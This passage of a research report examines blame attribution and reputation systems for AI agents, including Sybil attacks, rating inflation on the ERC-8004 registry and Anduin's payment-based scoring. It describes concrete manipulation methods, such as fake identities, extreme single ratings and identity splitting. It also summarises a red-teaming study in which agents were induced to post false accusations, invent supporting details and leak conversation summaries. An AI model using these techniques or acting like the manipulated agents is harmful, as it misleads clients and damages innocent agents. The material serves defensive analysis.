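Du and Chen had teams of language models solve school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a verifier. The researchers inserted faults and analysed about 145 failures. They measured a method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
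|---|---|
| A language model names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Replay with one step changed | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without access to the correct answer | 0.159 |

The comparison favours Audita, because the "correct" degrees of responsibility came from the same theory and duties that Audita uses. Under those duties, a solver and the agent that combined the answers shared responsibility for at least 95% of the failures, so a method that can blame only one agent was bound to do badly. The Shapley value outperformed Audita when the teams used the smallest of the three models tested. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

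A more telling test used 300 simulated robot accidents that no agent had caused. Audita blamed nobody, while language models given the same records named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

Audita lost its advantage on ordinary logs. The logs in Who&When have no signatures and do not allow re-runs, so only a reduced version of Audita could analyse them. That version identified the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41–51% for language models that only read the logs.

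The full system rests on three assumptions:

- Investigators can re-run the agents exactly. With models hosted by a provider, they usually have to rely on repeated runs and statistics.
- Agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, some responsibility became invisible, although Audita never assigned anyone too much.
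- Nobody steals a signing key. A thief could otherwise sign false messages in an innocent agent's name.

The calculation also becomes slow when many messages could have contributed to the failure. It took about one second with eight possible causes and about a minute with 14.

### An honest mistake may involve no breach

An agent can follow every rule, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can clear every agent that fulfilled its duties and also catch every wrong answer that caused harm. To catch every such answer, the auditor would have to know the right answers, which amounts to solving the task.

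Audita does not find an agent culpable for an honest mistake. That is reasonable in a dispute about fault, but a client choosing an agent for the next job also needs to know about honest mistakes. If A errs in 5% of runs and C in 30%, and all these errors are honest, Audita would find neither culpable. A reputation system therefore needs two entries, one for breaches of duty and one for how often the agent's own work was wrong given the input it received. The second has to come from checks against sources or from tasks with known answers.

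### What the records reveal and who should hold them

A record that can clear A of blame also contains whatever A was working on. In Laws and colleagues' protocol, each agent receives the entire trace, so the tenth agent in a chain can read everything the user and the first nine agents wrote, even if it needs only the last result. Storing old traces in an agent's memory would increase the risk. In the same researchers' attack tests, agents revealed up to 94% of the relevant past tasks in their memory to a malicious agent that asked for them. Reid and colleagues note that once such data reaches another company, the company it came from can no longer control its use.

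Hashes reduce the problem because they let people check content without publishing it. Audita publishes only hashes and can store the content separately in encrypted form. An operator can then make personal data unreadable by destroying the encryption key, and the published hash remains valid. But this may also destroy A's proof of what it received. If A's operator has kept a copy, anyone can compare it with the hash, so operators should keep their copies at least until the dispute period ends.

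*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts content by default and lets the holder reveal one event at a time. This protects confidential work, but an operator could reveal only the events that help its case, so an auditor should ask for every entry from the disputed run. Those entries may still be incomplete, because the recorder is not designed to guarantee that every event reaches it.

The second writer often needs to keep very little. Zhao recommends recording only what the auditor needs to decide the question, and limiting who can access the record and how long it is stored. The mail gateway in Zhao's example keeps a hash of each attachment, which is enough to show which file the agent sent if someone can produce the file.

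The operator of the orchestrator often holds the log, even though its own agent may be under investigation. Du and Chen suggest that when several companies are involved, the operator, the vendors and an insurer should all sign each published hash, so that none of them can rewrite the record alone. Reid and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which each company keeps and signs the part of the log about its own agents, and a shared identity system links the parts. This keeps more confidential material inside each company, but the investigation then depends on every company handing over its part when asked.

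The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for the uses it lists as high-risk and from August 2028 for regulated products. But as Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Anyone who supplies an agent to another company's team would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand on the right to keep signed copies of what the agent receives and receipts for what it delivers.

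## Which reputation rules resist fake identities and collusion?

Rules that start from the judge's own dealings resist fake identities best, because an attacker can't invent a link from an honest agent. Rules that compute one public ranking purely from the pattern of who praised whom can't resist them at all. However, the more resistant rules give many newcomers no score, and some still let an attacker collect a modest score for each of a thousand identities.

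Signed records don't prevent fake identities, because one operator can hold the keys to any number of Sybil identities, which appear to be independent participants.

### Private history and shared history

A client can avoid false reports altogether by relying only on its private history, meaning its own past dealings. But it will have dealt with very few of the available agents.

Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated this problem for file sharing. At the start, a third of the players always helped others, a third never did, and a third helped those who had given enough relative to what they had taken. Players could switch to whichever strategy seemed to score better. The average score per round could range from 0, when nobody helped, to 6, when everybody did. With private history, a group of 60 players averaged 3.7, but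 a group of 120 averaged 0.5, because players in the larger group met the same partner less often.

Private history also fails when agents can't return help directly. Suppose A wants something from B, B from C, and C from A. If each agent remembers only its own dealings, B never learns that A has helped C, so B refuses A. For the same reason, C refuses B and A refuses C.

In a simple game from *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), players meet in random pairs. If everyone can see everyone's record, cooperation can last as long as players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If they remember only their own partners, players in a group of 100 have to value the next round about 99% as much.

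Shared history fixes both problems by letting B see that A helped C. But C can also falsely tell B that A helped. When records are shared, agents write part of each other's records, and they can abuse this in two ways. Self-promotion means raising one's own score with false praise, usually from fake identities or accomplices. Slander means lowering a rival's score with false complaints. An agent with a bad record can also resort to whitewashing, which means dropping the damaged identity and starting again under a new one. To counter whitewashing, Feldman and colleagues propose treating each stranger according to how recent strangers have behaved.

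### How trust travels in EigenTrust

EigenTrust, a scoring rule for file-sharing networks, combines everyone's reports into one score per agent. Each agent counts its good dealings with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones, and divides its praise in proportion. The score of agent j is then

tⱼ = (1 − β)·Σ cᵢⱼ·tᵢ + β·pⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's praise that goes to j, β is a number between 0 and 1, and p gives extra weight to agents that the system trusts from the outset. An easy way to picture this is a visitor who moves from agent to agent. With probability 1 − β the visitor follows the current agent's praise, and otherwise it jumps back to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends there.

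In this example with three agents, A is pre-trusted and β is 0.2. A gives 80% of its praise to B and 20% to C. B splits its praise equally between A and C, and C praises only A. The table shows the resulting scores and what happens when an agent changes its praise.

| Situation | A | B | C | C's fake identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | – |
| B gives all its praise to C | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.29 | – |
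| C and a fake identity praise only each other | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the second row, C overtakes B only because B praised it more. In the last row, C gets the highest score without an accomplice, because the visitor that reaches C goes back and forth between C and the fake until it jumps to A.

The pre-trusted agent limits the damage. C and its fake hold 0.56 between them, and a hundred more fakes wouldn't raise that total, because trust reaches them only through A and B. PageRank is more exposed because its visitor can jump to any page at random, including fake ones, so an attacker gains from each page it adds. But EigenTrust needs somebody to choose the pre-trusted agents, so it is not fully decentralised, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*.

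Undeserved blame spreads through the same links, as in the earlier example where A's score fell because C's did. Suppose B had given half its praise to a fourth agent, D, instead of C. D praises only A, and nobody else praises D. D's score is then 0.12. If A wrongly blames B for a failed run and cuts B's share of its praise from 80% to 40%, B's score falls from 0.31 to 0.17 and D's falls to 0.07.

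### Why no public ranking can be Sybil-proof

Other reputation rules share this weakness with EigenTrust and PageRank. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except useless ones that give everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' names. Here, a function is Sybil-proof if no agent can use fake identities to match or overtake an agent that had outranked it.

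The proof works by copying. Suppose C wants to catch up with A, which has the highest score.

1. C registers a fake identity for every other agent in the system, such as A′ for A and B′ for B.
2. C recreates every link among them, with itself as the point where the real network and the copy meet. If B praised A, then B′ praises A′.
3. The two halves are now mirror images. A rule that looks only at the pattern of links can't tell which half is real, so it has to give A′ exactly the same score as A.

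C used to rank below A and now owns an identity that ranks level with A. Copying a market of a million agents would take a million registrations, but Loiseau cites a stronger version of the theorem that holds even when an attacker can add only one identity.

So a public leaderboard needs information that the attacker can't copy, such as a list of agents known to be good, a check that each identity belongs to a different owner, or a deposit large enough to make identities expensive. Even that may not be enough. The theorem doesn't apply to EigenTrust, because EigenTrust treats its pre-trusted agent differently from the others, but C still reached the top of the table with one fake identity.

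### Counting only trust that reaches the judge

Another way to break the symmetry is to compute a separate score for each judge, starting from the partners that judge has already found reliable. The usual method, maximum flow, treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust or past business behind it. An agent's score is the most that could flow through the pipes from the judge to that agent.

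Suppose a judge has 5 units of trust in A and 3 in B, while A has 2 in C and B has 1 in C. At most 3 units can flow from the judge to C, so C scores 3. C can register a thousand fake identities and connect them with links of a million units each, but any trust that reaches them from the judge must first pass through the two small links that A and B control. C's score stays at 3, and no fake can score more.

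In Feldman and colleagues' file-sharing example, B believes C's report about A only if C has already helped B. In their simulations, cooperation continued even when a third of the population colluded. Post, Shah and Mislove designed Bazaar, a system for online marketplaces that computes the maximum flow between buyer and seller over past successful transactions. Bazaar treats a proposed purchase as safe only if this flow exceeds the purchase amount, so a flow of 3 would cover a purchase of 2 but not one of 10.

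This protection reduces coverage. An agent with no chain of links from the judge scores zero, however good it is, and a judge with no history can't score anyone. Each judge also has its own scores, so there's no single ranking to publish, and the computation takes longer. Feldman and colleagues' version takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents makes it take eight times as long. Their faster version is less effective.

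Maximum flow stops an attacker from raising its own score but may not stop it from lowering a rival's. Suppose the judge has 3 units of trust in C and 2 in D, and C has 3 in D. D scores 5 and C scores 3. If C withdraws its trust in D, D's score drops to 2 and C ranks above D. Loiseau says that maximum flow is not Sybil-proof for rankings, while Stannat and colleagues say that it is. The example supports Loiseau if the attacker may also change how much trust it reports in others, which an agent in an open market can do.

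Loiseau adds that PathRank, which ranks agents by the length of the shortest chain of links from the judge, is Sybil-proof for both scores and rankings. An attacker can only affect agents that the judge reaches through the attacker, and those already rank below it. However, the judge ignores most of the evidence, since an agent recommended by one partner gets the same rank as an agent recommended by fifty.

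### A thousand identities with one modest score each

None of this helps much if an attacker doesn't need a high score. For example, if the judge hires any agent that scores at least 2, all of C's fakes with a score of 3 qualify.

Whether a fake identity's own score matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Seuken and Parkes (2011) explain in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*. A website owner who creates fake pages to promote the real one doesn't care how the fake pages rank. But in a network where agents do work for each other, a fake with a good score is useful in itself because it can claim work from others. Seuken and Parkes studied scores of this second type, which rise when an agent does work for others and fall when it receives work. The operator of AI agents in a marketplace seems closer to this case, since it gets paid whichever of its identities wins the job.

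They proved that an attacker can always obtain unlimited work for free if a scoring rule meets four conditions:

- Adding an agent that has dealt with nobody changes no scores.
- Scores don't depend on agents' names.
- One good report from a partner of the judge can lift a stranger above the starting score.
- Agents gain nothing by misreporting their dealings.

Suppose the judge trusts C, and C truthfully reports that a newcomer did some work for C, which earns the newcomer enough credit to get help from the judge. C could instead register a fake identity and make the same report about it. The judge cannot tell the two apart, so the fake gets help too. When the fake has used up its credit, C can register another.

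Ten years later, Stannat and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found a flaw in this proof. The judge trusts C only because C once did real work for it, and Seuken and Parkes had not counted that work as effort the attack requires. They agreed with the correction when the Delft group wrote to them.

The Delft group showed that the attacker's gain is again unlimited relative to the work done if adding another fake doesn't lower the scores of the earlier ones. Suppose C does 10 units of work for the judge and then vouches for fakes that can each obtain 5 units. Twenty fakes gain 100 units and 200 gain 1,000, for the same 10 units of work. The Delft group note that maximum flow is open to this attack, although no single fake ever scores more than C.

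To stop an agent from inflating its total score by vouching for many fakes, a rule must split a fixed amount of credit among them instead of giving each the full amount. Rules based on a random walk, such as PageRank, generally do this. Combined with limits on long chains and multiple paths, this keeps the attacker's total score in proportion to what it has earned honestly. But the rule can't distinguish fakes from honest newcomers, so if an agent vouches for ten excellent newcomers, they also have to share the credit that one of them would have received alone.

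Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that even this guarantee is loose. It only requires the ratio of what an attacker gains to what it puts in to be finite, so it would permit an attack that returns 50 times what was put in. A limit on scores also may not limit the work that an attacker receives. Their example is a PageRank-style rule personalised to the judge, in which all scores add up to 1. An attacker can still exploit it by adding one fake identity and linking heavily to and from it, as C did in the table above.

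Seuken and Parkes suggest a different defence, which is to recompute an agent's score with every possible group of up to K other agents removed and keep the lowest result. An attacker with no more than K fakes can't obtain unlimited work, because one of the calculations leaves all of them out. The judge also has to ignore any newcomer with too few independent reports. In a network of 100 agents, even K = 2 requires about 5,000 calculations. Seuken and Parkes were thinking of people with one internet address at home and another at work, for whom a third would be costly. For software agents that can register in bulk, K would have to be far larger.

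Limiting the damage from manipulation may be more realistic than ruling it out. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that lets honest users deal with each other reliably and limits the harm each malicious or incompetent user can do. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions.

### Splitting an identity to get a larger Shapley share

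Attackers can also use fake identities to exploit rules for dividing credit. Flashbots' *Mechanism Design with Sybils* lists the Shapley value among the classic methods that become vulnerable when anyone can create identities freely.

In a pipeline that fails if any of its three agents, A, B and C, is missing, each gets a third of the credit, as explained earlier. If C splits its step between two identities that are both indispensable, the pipeline has four members with a quarter of the credit each, so C gets half. With ten identities, C would get ten twelfths, or 83%, and A's share would fall from 33% to 8%, although the work is unchanged.

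The trick also works when A and C can each do the whole job. If C registers a second copy of itself, its share rises from half to two thirds.

A scorer could prevent both by dividing the credit among owners instead of identities, if it knew who owned each identity. Fixing each role's share before the work starts would also help, as long as C can't invent new roles. Splitting also lets a careless agent like C put the risky part of its work under one identity and the safe part under another, then discard the first when it has too many failures.

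### Collusion among real users

Users can collude without creating fake identities. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, searched the complete logs of Maze, a large Chinese file-sharing network, for users who were cheating together. Maze awarded points for uploads and deducted fewer points for the matching downloads, so two users could both gain points by sending the same file back and forth. The researchers found collusion patterns similar to those of web spammers, who link groups of pages to each other to raise their search ranking.

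Checking identities wouldn't stop two real Maze users from colluding to raise each other's scores. The obvious fix is to make each exchange add up to zero, so that one side loses whatever the other gains. Agents can collude in the same way if they can praise each other without giving anything up, which is one reason some researchers prefer to count payments.

### Anduin: reputation from payments

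*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies maximum flow to a real market for AI agents. Its data cover 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of the request. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

Anduin links each buyer to the providers it has paid in the past 90 days. To rate a new provider for a buyer, it looks for other buyers, called "co-users", who have paid both the new provider and at least one of the providers linked to that buyer.

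The researchers compared three ways of measuring how much trust passes through co-users from a provider the buyer knows to a new one. Suppose the buyer has paid the known provider $4. One co-user has paid each provider $8, and another has paid each $1.

- Strict maximum flow gives the new provider a score of 4, because no more than the buyer's own $4 can leave the buyer.
- The summed version calculates the flow through each co-user separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
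- The amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who link the two providers and lets them share the resulting $8 freely. The score is 8.

An attacker can pay itself repeatedly, losing only a transaction fee each time, about 1.7 cents on average. But its fake buyers become co-users only by paying a provider that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, the score of an attacker's provider can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid to outsiders, however many fake identities it creates.

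They tested the rules on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. The table shows how often each rule had put that provider first, out of about 380 candidates on average. It also shows what an attacker would have had to spend to rank its own provider first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Right provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
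|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Co-users' spending on the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

With a different weighting of payments, the amplified version reached 23.6%. That is far better than counting buyers but hardly better than counting co-users, so the gain in accuracy comes mainly from looking at similar buyers, and flow adds the protection. Reaching first place under the amplified rule would cost 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, compared with 0.9% if the rule only counted co-users. Strict maximum flow sets the tightest limit, but it is a poor way to choose because it produced ties between several candidates for 78% of buyers.

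The costs are not always prohibitive. Taking first place with the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612 in 90 days, would cost $291. An attacker that needs the known provider's services anyway would lose even less.

The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker could get round this by first selling the buyer something cheap and genuine, say for $1. A hundred fake identities could then each pay $1 to the provider that made the sale and $1 to the provider the attacker wants to promote, and the attacker would keep all of this money. Under the summed rule, the promoted provider would score 100, for about $3.40 in fees. Under strict maximum flow, its score could not exceed the buyer's own spending, and in this case could not exceed $1. The accurate versions of Anduin therefore depend more on this assumption than strict maximum flow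 does, although strict maximum flow is unsuitable for ranking.

### A payment shows use, not quality

Anduin's accuracy figures measure whether it predicted which provider a buyer would pay next, not whether that provider did good work. About half of all the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, and a buyer who was disappointed and never came back looks much like one who needed the service only once. Repeat business is better evidence. When the researchers counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, accuracy rose to 25.5%. Counting days also forces an attacker to wait, although it is hard to put a dollar value on the delay.

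The test also covers a small and unusual group. Of about 137,000 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and the 813 are the ones who tried an established provider that was new to them. Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used in most x402 payments, and Circle has an interest in showing that payment records are valuable. But the alternatives have weaknesses too, and voluntary ratings in the open registries are scarce.

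Judging agents by payments still causes problems when they work in teams. If several agents receive money at one address, Anduin merges their histories, and a good agent's customers make a bad one look more credible. If a client stops paying for a whole pipeline because of C's mistakes, A loses the repeat business too. But Anduin has no way to record complaints, so nobody can file a false one against A.

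### What happens when links can be negative

A reputation system that doesn't accept complaints is slow to flag a bad agent. *TrustFlow*, the proposal to treat paid delegations as signs of trust, therefore also allows negative links, which lower the score of the agent they point to.

Negative links would spread blame beyond the agent that received the complaint. Suppose each link passes on 80% of the rater's score multiplied by the link's weight. B, with a score of 0.6, gives A a negative link with a weight of 0.25 after a run that C ruined. A's score falls by 0.12. If half of A's praise goes to D, then D loses about 0.05, even though it wasn't involved in the run. If an agent's score fell below zero, its praise would lower the recipient's score and its complaints would raise the target's, unless the rule stopped negative scores from being passed on.

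Maximum flow can limit slander the same way it limits praise. Seuken and Parkes describe a malicious agent that falsely claims to have done a million units of work for its victim, so that the victim looks like a freeloader and gets no more help. If the judge counts a report only up to the amount of work the reporter has done, a false claim from an agent that has done 10 units counts for at most 10.

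This protects A from liars but not from honest mistakes. B has earned its influence, so when it sincerely blames A for C's error, the complaint counts against A like any other.

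## How reliable are the open reputation registries AI agents use now?

Clients can't yet rely on the ratings in ERC-8004, the open registry that researchers have studied most closely. Most of these ratings cite no job and appear to come from coordinated raters, and anyone can add one for a few cents or less. A rating also has no field for the other agents that worked on a job, so it can't show whose mistake the client is complaining about.

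### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a draft standard meant to help agents find and judge strangers without relying on a company in the middle. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together, and launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it.
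- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings.
- The validation registry is meant for independent checks, such as re-running a job. By mid-May 2026, it was not yet in use on the main networks.

A rating consists of the agent's number, the rater's address (similar to an account number), a value and two optional tags, such as "uptime". The rater can link to a file that names the task or gives proof of payment, but the registry doesn't require the file or check it. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. The rater can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can reply to a rating.

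Anyone reading the registry can request an average score and choose which raters and tags to include, so there is no official score. The standard warns that an average over all raters is open to Sybil attacks, and it leaves finding trustworthy raters to outside services that have yet to emerge.

An earlier draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was stricter about who could rate an agent. When an agent accepted a task, it authorised that client to leave a rating. This would have kept out complaints from strangers, although an operator could still have authorised its own fake clients.

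Ratings can also outlast the operator that earned them. The Ethereum standard makes each identity a token its owner can transfer. The ratings stay with the agent's number, so a buyer takes over a record of somebody else's conduct.

### Most raters share a funder with other raters

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Many of the registered agents were only placeholders. Just 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

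To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced each rater to the address that first funded it, then to the address that first funded that one, and so on. A new address normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can write a rating, because every entry costs a fee. The researchers flagged raters whose funding traced back to the same source, even if the raters were active on different blockchains.

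| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

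A second calculation in the study puts the share of agents with no ratings left at 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, which makes little difference.

Self-promotion explains only part of this activity. On Ethereum, flagged ratings tended to raise scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points, and by 16 for agents that offered a service. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores by about 9 points. Those ratings could be slander, but one large group there gave a value of 70 in almost three quarters of its ratings, which looks more like an automatic template. On Base, flagged raters had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no description file, although a client could not find out what those agents do.

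### Why the average is not a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score, and the registry fails all of them.

An agent's average rating is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale, but raters use the value field for yes-or-no answers, marks out of 5 or 100, response times and even revenue in dollars. If an agent gets 1 (yes) for being reachable and 95 out of 100 for quality, its average is 48, although both ratings are favourable. Averaging only the ratings that share a tag doesn't solve this, because some raters used the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100.

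A single rater also shouldn't be able to move the score very far. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating can move the average to any target τ if its value is

(n + 1)·τ − n·m

An attacker can raise an agent's average from 60 over ten ratings to 90 by submitting a single rating of 390 (11 × 90 − 10 × 60). The registry accepts this because its only limit on a rating's size is a number with 38 zeros. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. A scoring service could ignore values outside 0–100, but the attacker could still raise the average from 60 to 90 with thirty ratings of 100, for about eight cents on Base.

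*Ratings should reflect real dealings.* Between 95% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the kind of payment x402 uses. The others may have used a free service or paid another way, but a reader can't verify their experiences.

The last condition is that manipulation should cost more than it can earn. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. An attacker wouldn't necessarily gain that much, but ratings cost so little that even a small gain would make an attack worthwhile.

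Scores for the same agent on different blockchains also hardly agree. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the rank correlation was only 0.05. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it seems, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and their operators' claims to be running the same agent on both chains were unverified.

### Could the method flag honest raters?

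The method could flag independent raters, because a shared funder doesn't prove a shared operator. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange. If an exchange pays its customers from one address, two strangers who use it will have the same first funder, and the method will flag both. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. They don't report excluding exchanges or measuring how often the method flags independent raters. Tracing funders back through several steps makes accidental links more likely.

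The main safeguard is a separate check of how the groups behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, a single funder was linked to 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the ratings there. These raters seem very unlikely to have been independent, so it seems safe to conclude that one group dominates that blockchain's ratings. In the Ethereum example, nine raters gave 90 ratings to just three agents, which is also suspicious, but those are only 3% of Ethereum's ratings.

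The example from Base shows that the method can also miss groups. Eighty addresses each gave ten agents a value of 100, and 79 of those addresses did nothing afterwards. A smart contract had funded the addresses, so the rule for flagging shared funders would not have linked them. The researchers found the group by tracing who operated the contract.

Coordination isn't always deceptive. A service that tests thousands of agents and posts the results from several addresses would have one funder and use the same tags across many agents. Common tags on Base include "contractrisk" and "counterparty", which could come from automated risk checks. Results from such a service should count as one opinion rather than many, but they may still be accurate.

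Ratings that cite a payment offer a partial test of the method. If it mostly caught fake raters, it should flag a smaller share of these ratings than of those without evidence. On Base, it flagged 92.6% of both. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment means little, because anyone can fill in the field. But 669 of the 770 ratings that cited a payment contained an identifier that matched a real one. Only 57 escaped flagging, so at least 612 flagged ratings cited a real payment. Operators may have paid themselves, raters may have copied other people's payment identifiers from the public ledger, or the method may have flagged paying customers.

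The flagged shares may therefore overstate how many raters are fake. Comparing the funders with lists of known exchange addresses would help show by how much. The four conditions would still fail even if every flagged rater were honest.

A wrong flag can also hurt the agents that received the ratings. An agent that loses all its ratings this way should count as unrated. If a scoring service instead treated flagged praise as a sign that the recipient had cheated, an attacker could spend 27 cents to give a rival on Base a hundred perfect ratings and discredit it.

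### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed unit and range for each tag, and one standard tag for an overall rating. They also recommend replacing the average with a median or a similar measure that extreme values can't distort, and limiting how much each rater counts. One rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median alone wouldn't be enough on Base, because flagged raters wrote most of the ratings there.

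They also want every rating to refer to a verifiable interaction, or at least a count of the ratings that do. To make influence more expensive, they suggest requiring a deposit that a rater loses after a successful dispute, or giving more weight to raters who have paid more, an idea similar to Anduin's. They would also limit the combined influence of raters who share a funder, which would affect honest raters less than deleting their ratings. If 500 customers of one exchange rated an agent, a limit would reduce their influence but not eliminate it.

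The registry could also check the raters. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes credentials that let a participant prove a claim, such as being a real person, without revealing its identity. If raters used them, customers of the same exchange might be able to show that they weren't fake identities created by one operator.

The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the ERC-8004 standard. 0G Labs (2026), a company that had deployed the identity and reputation registries on its own network, still described ERC-8004 as a draft in July 2026.

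### A smear on a platform where agents vote

False ratings can also come from agents that are not trying to deceive. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, ran on a GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-class model, and had weeks of history. The agents voted on each other's posts, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

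In one test, an attacker called Alice got a trusted agent, Bob, to post a false warning that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. Alice then nudged a few other agents to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from Bob. Some agents invented supporting details, such as that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

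The researchers don't say how far Charlie's score fell or whether it lost access to any tools. But the attack could damage the records of three other agents without putting Alice's own at risk. Charlie was accused of something it hadn't done, and the agent that defended it lost votes. Bob publicly made a false claim that its owner had neither written nor approved, and nothing in the public activity pointed to Alice. A signature on the post would correctly identify Bob, but to find Alice, an investigator would also need a record of what Bob had received, as in the signed traces described earlier. Microsoft Research recommends clear records of which agents communicated what to whom.

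In another test, Alice registered three identities with official-sounding names. Each one contacted a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and then listed five agents it had been messaging, with summaries of the conversations. Others refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". An agent that checks a reputation by asking other agents can be fooled in the same way.

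These attacks were staged on one platform, with models that are no longer the strongest, so they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The agents also showed signs of resistance. After one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, others repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

### A rating covers the whole job

Even an honest and well-documented rating in ERC-8004 can contaminate a reputation. Suppose a client hires agent A to write a report, A hires agent C to do the research, and C supplies a wrong figure. The client may not know that C exists, so it rates A 10 out of 100, and C's record doesn't change.

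The damage to A depends on how many ratings it already has. Its average falls from 95 to 91 if it has 20 earlier ratings, but to 67 if it has only two. Rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings on average, so a single misdirected complaint could outweigh most of what a client knows about an agent.

A could reply to the rating and link to the message in which C gave the wrong figure. But the registry's average ignores replies, and the client doesn't have to withdraw the rating. A could also rate C, since A was C's client. Agents that hire others are well placed to report on them, but OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that agents on Ethereum rarely rate each other. Such ratings could be more common than they appear if some agents rate from addresses they haven't linked to their registration.

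Proof of payment would not solve the problem either. Of the 669 payments that Xiong and colleagues could match to ratings on Base, 668 went to a single escrow account, which holds the client's money until the work is done. The account then pays the agent, typically at an address that doesn't match the one in the agent's registration. Other clients pay agents directly, but several agents may share one address. The researchers therefore often couldn't tell which agent a client had paid, and it is even harder to tell from a payment record who did which part of the work.

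A companion standard, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), could at least tie ratings to jobs. It proposes that a client deposits the payment, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator alone decides whether the job is complete. The evaluator can attach a reason that reputation systems such as ERC-8004 could use. But each job has only one provider, so a verdict on A's report would also cover C's research. C would get a separate verdict only if A opened a second job for C, and the verdicts would assign the error correctly only if that job's evaluator noticed the wrong figure.

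## Does a reputation change how an AI agent behaves?

A reputation can change an AI agent's behaviour if the agent sees the record and remembers it, or if its operator acts on it. In one set of experiments, language-model agents that tracked each other's reputations cooperated 85–98% of the time, compared with 9–19% for those that did not. Market experiments have had more mixed results. A bad record can also lead an operator to drop the agent's identity instead of improving its work.

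### A record can outlive the agent that earned it

An operator can replace an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory while its name and ratings stay the same. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that ratings therefore attach to a container, such as a registered name or a payment address, rather than to the configuration that determines what the agent does.

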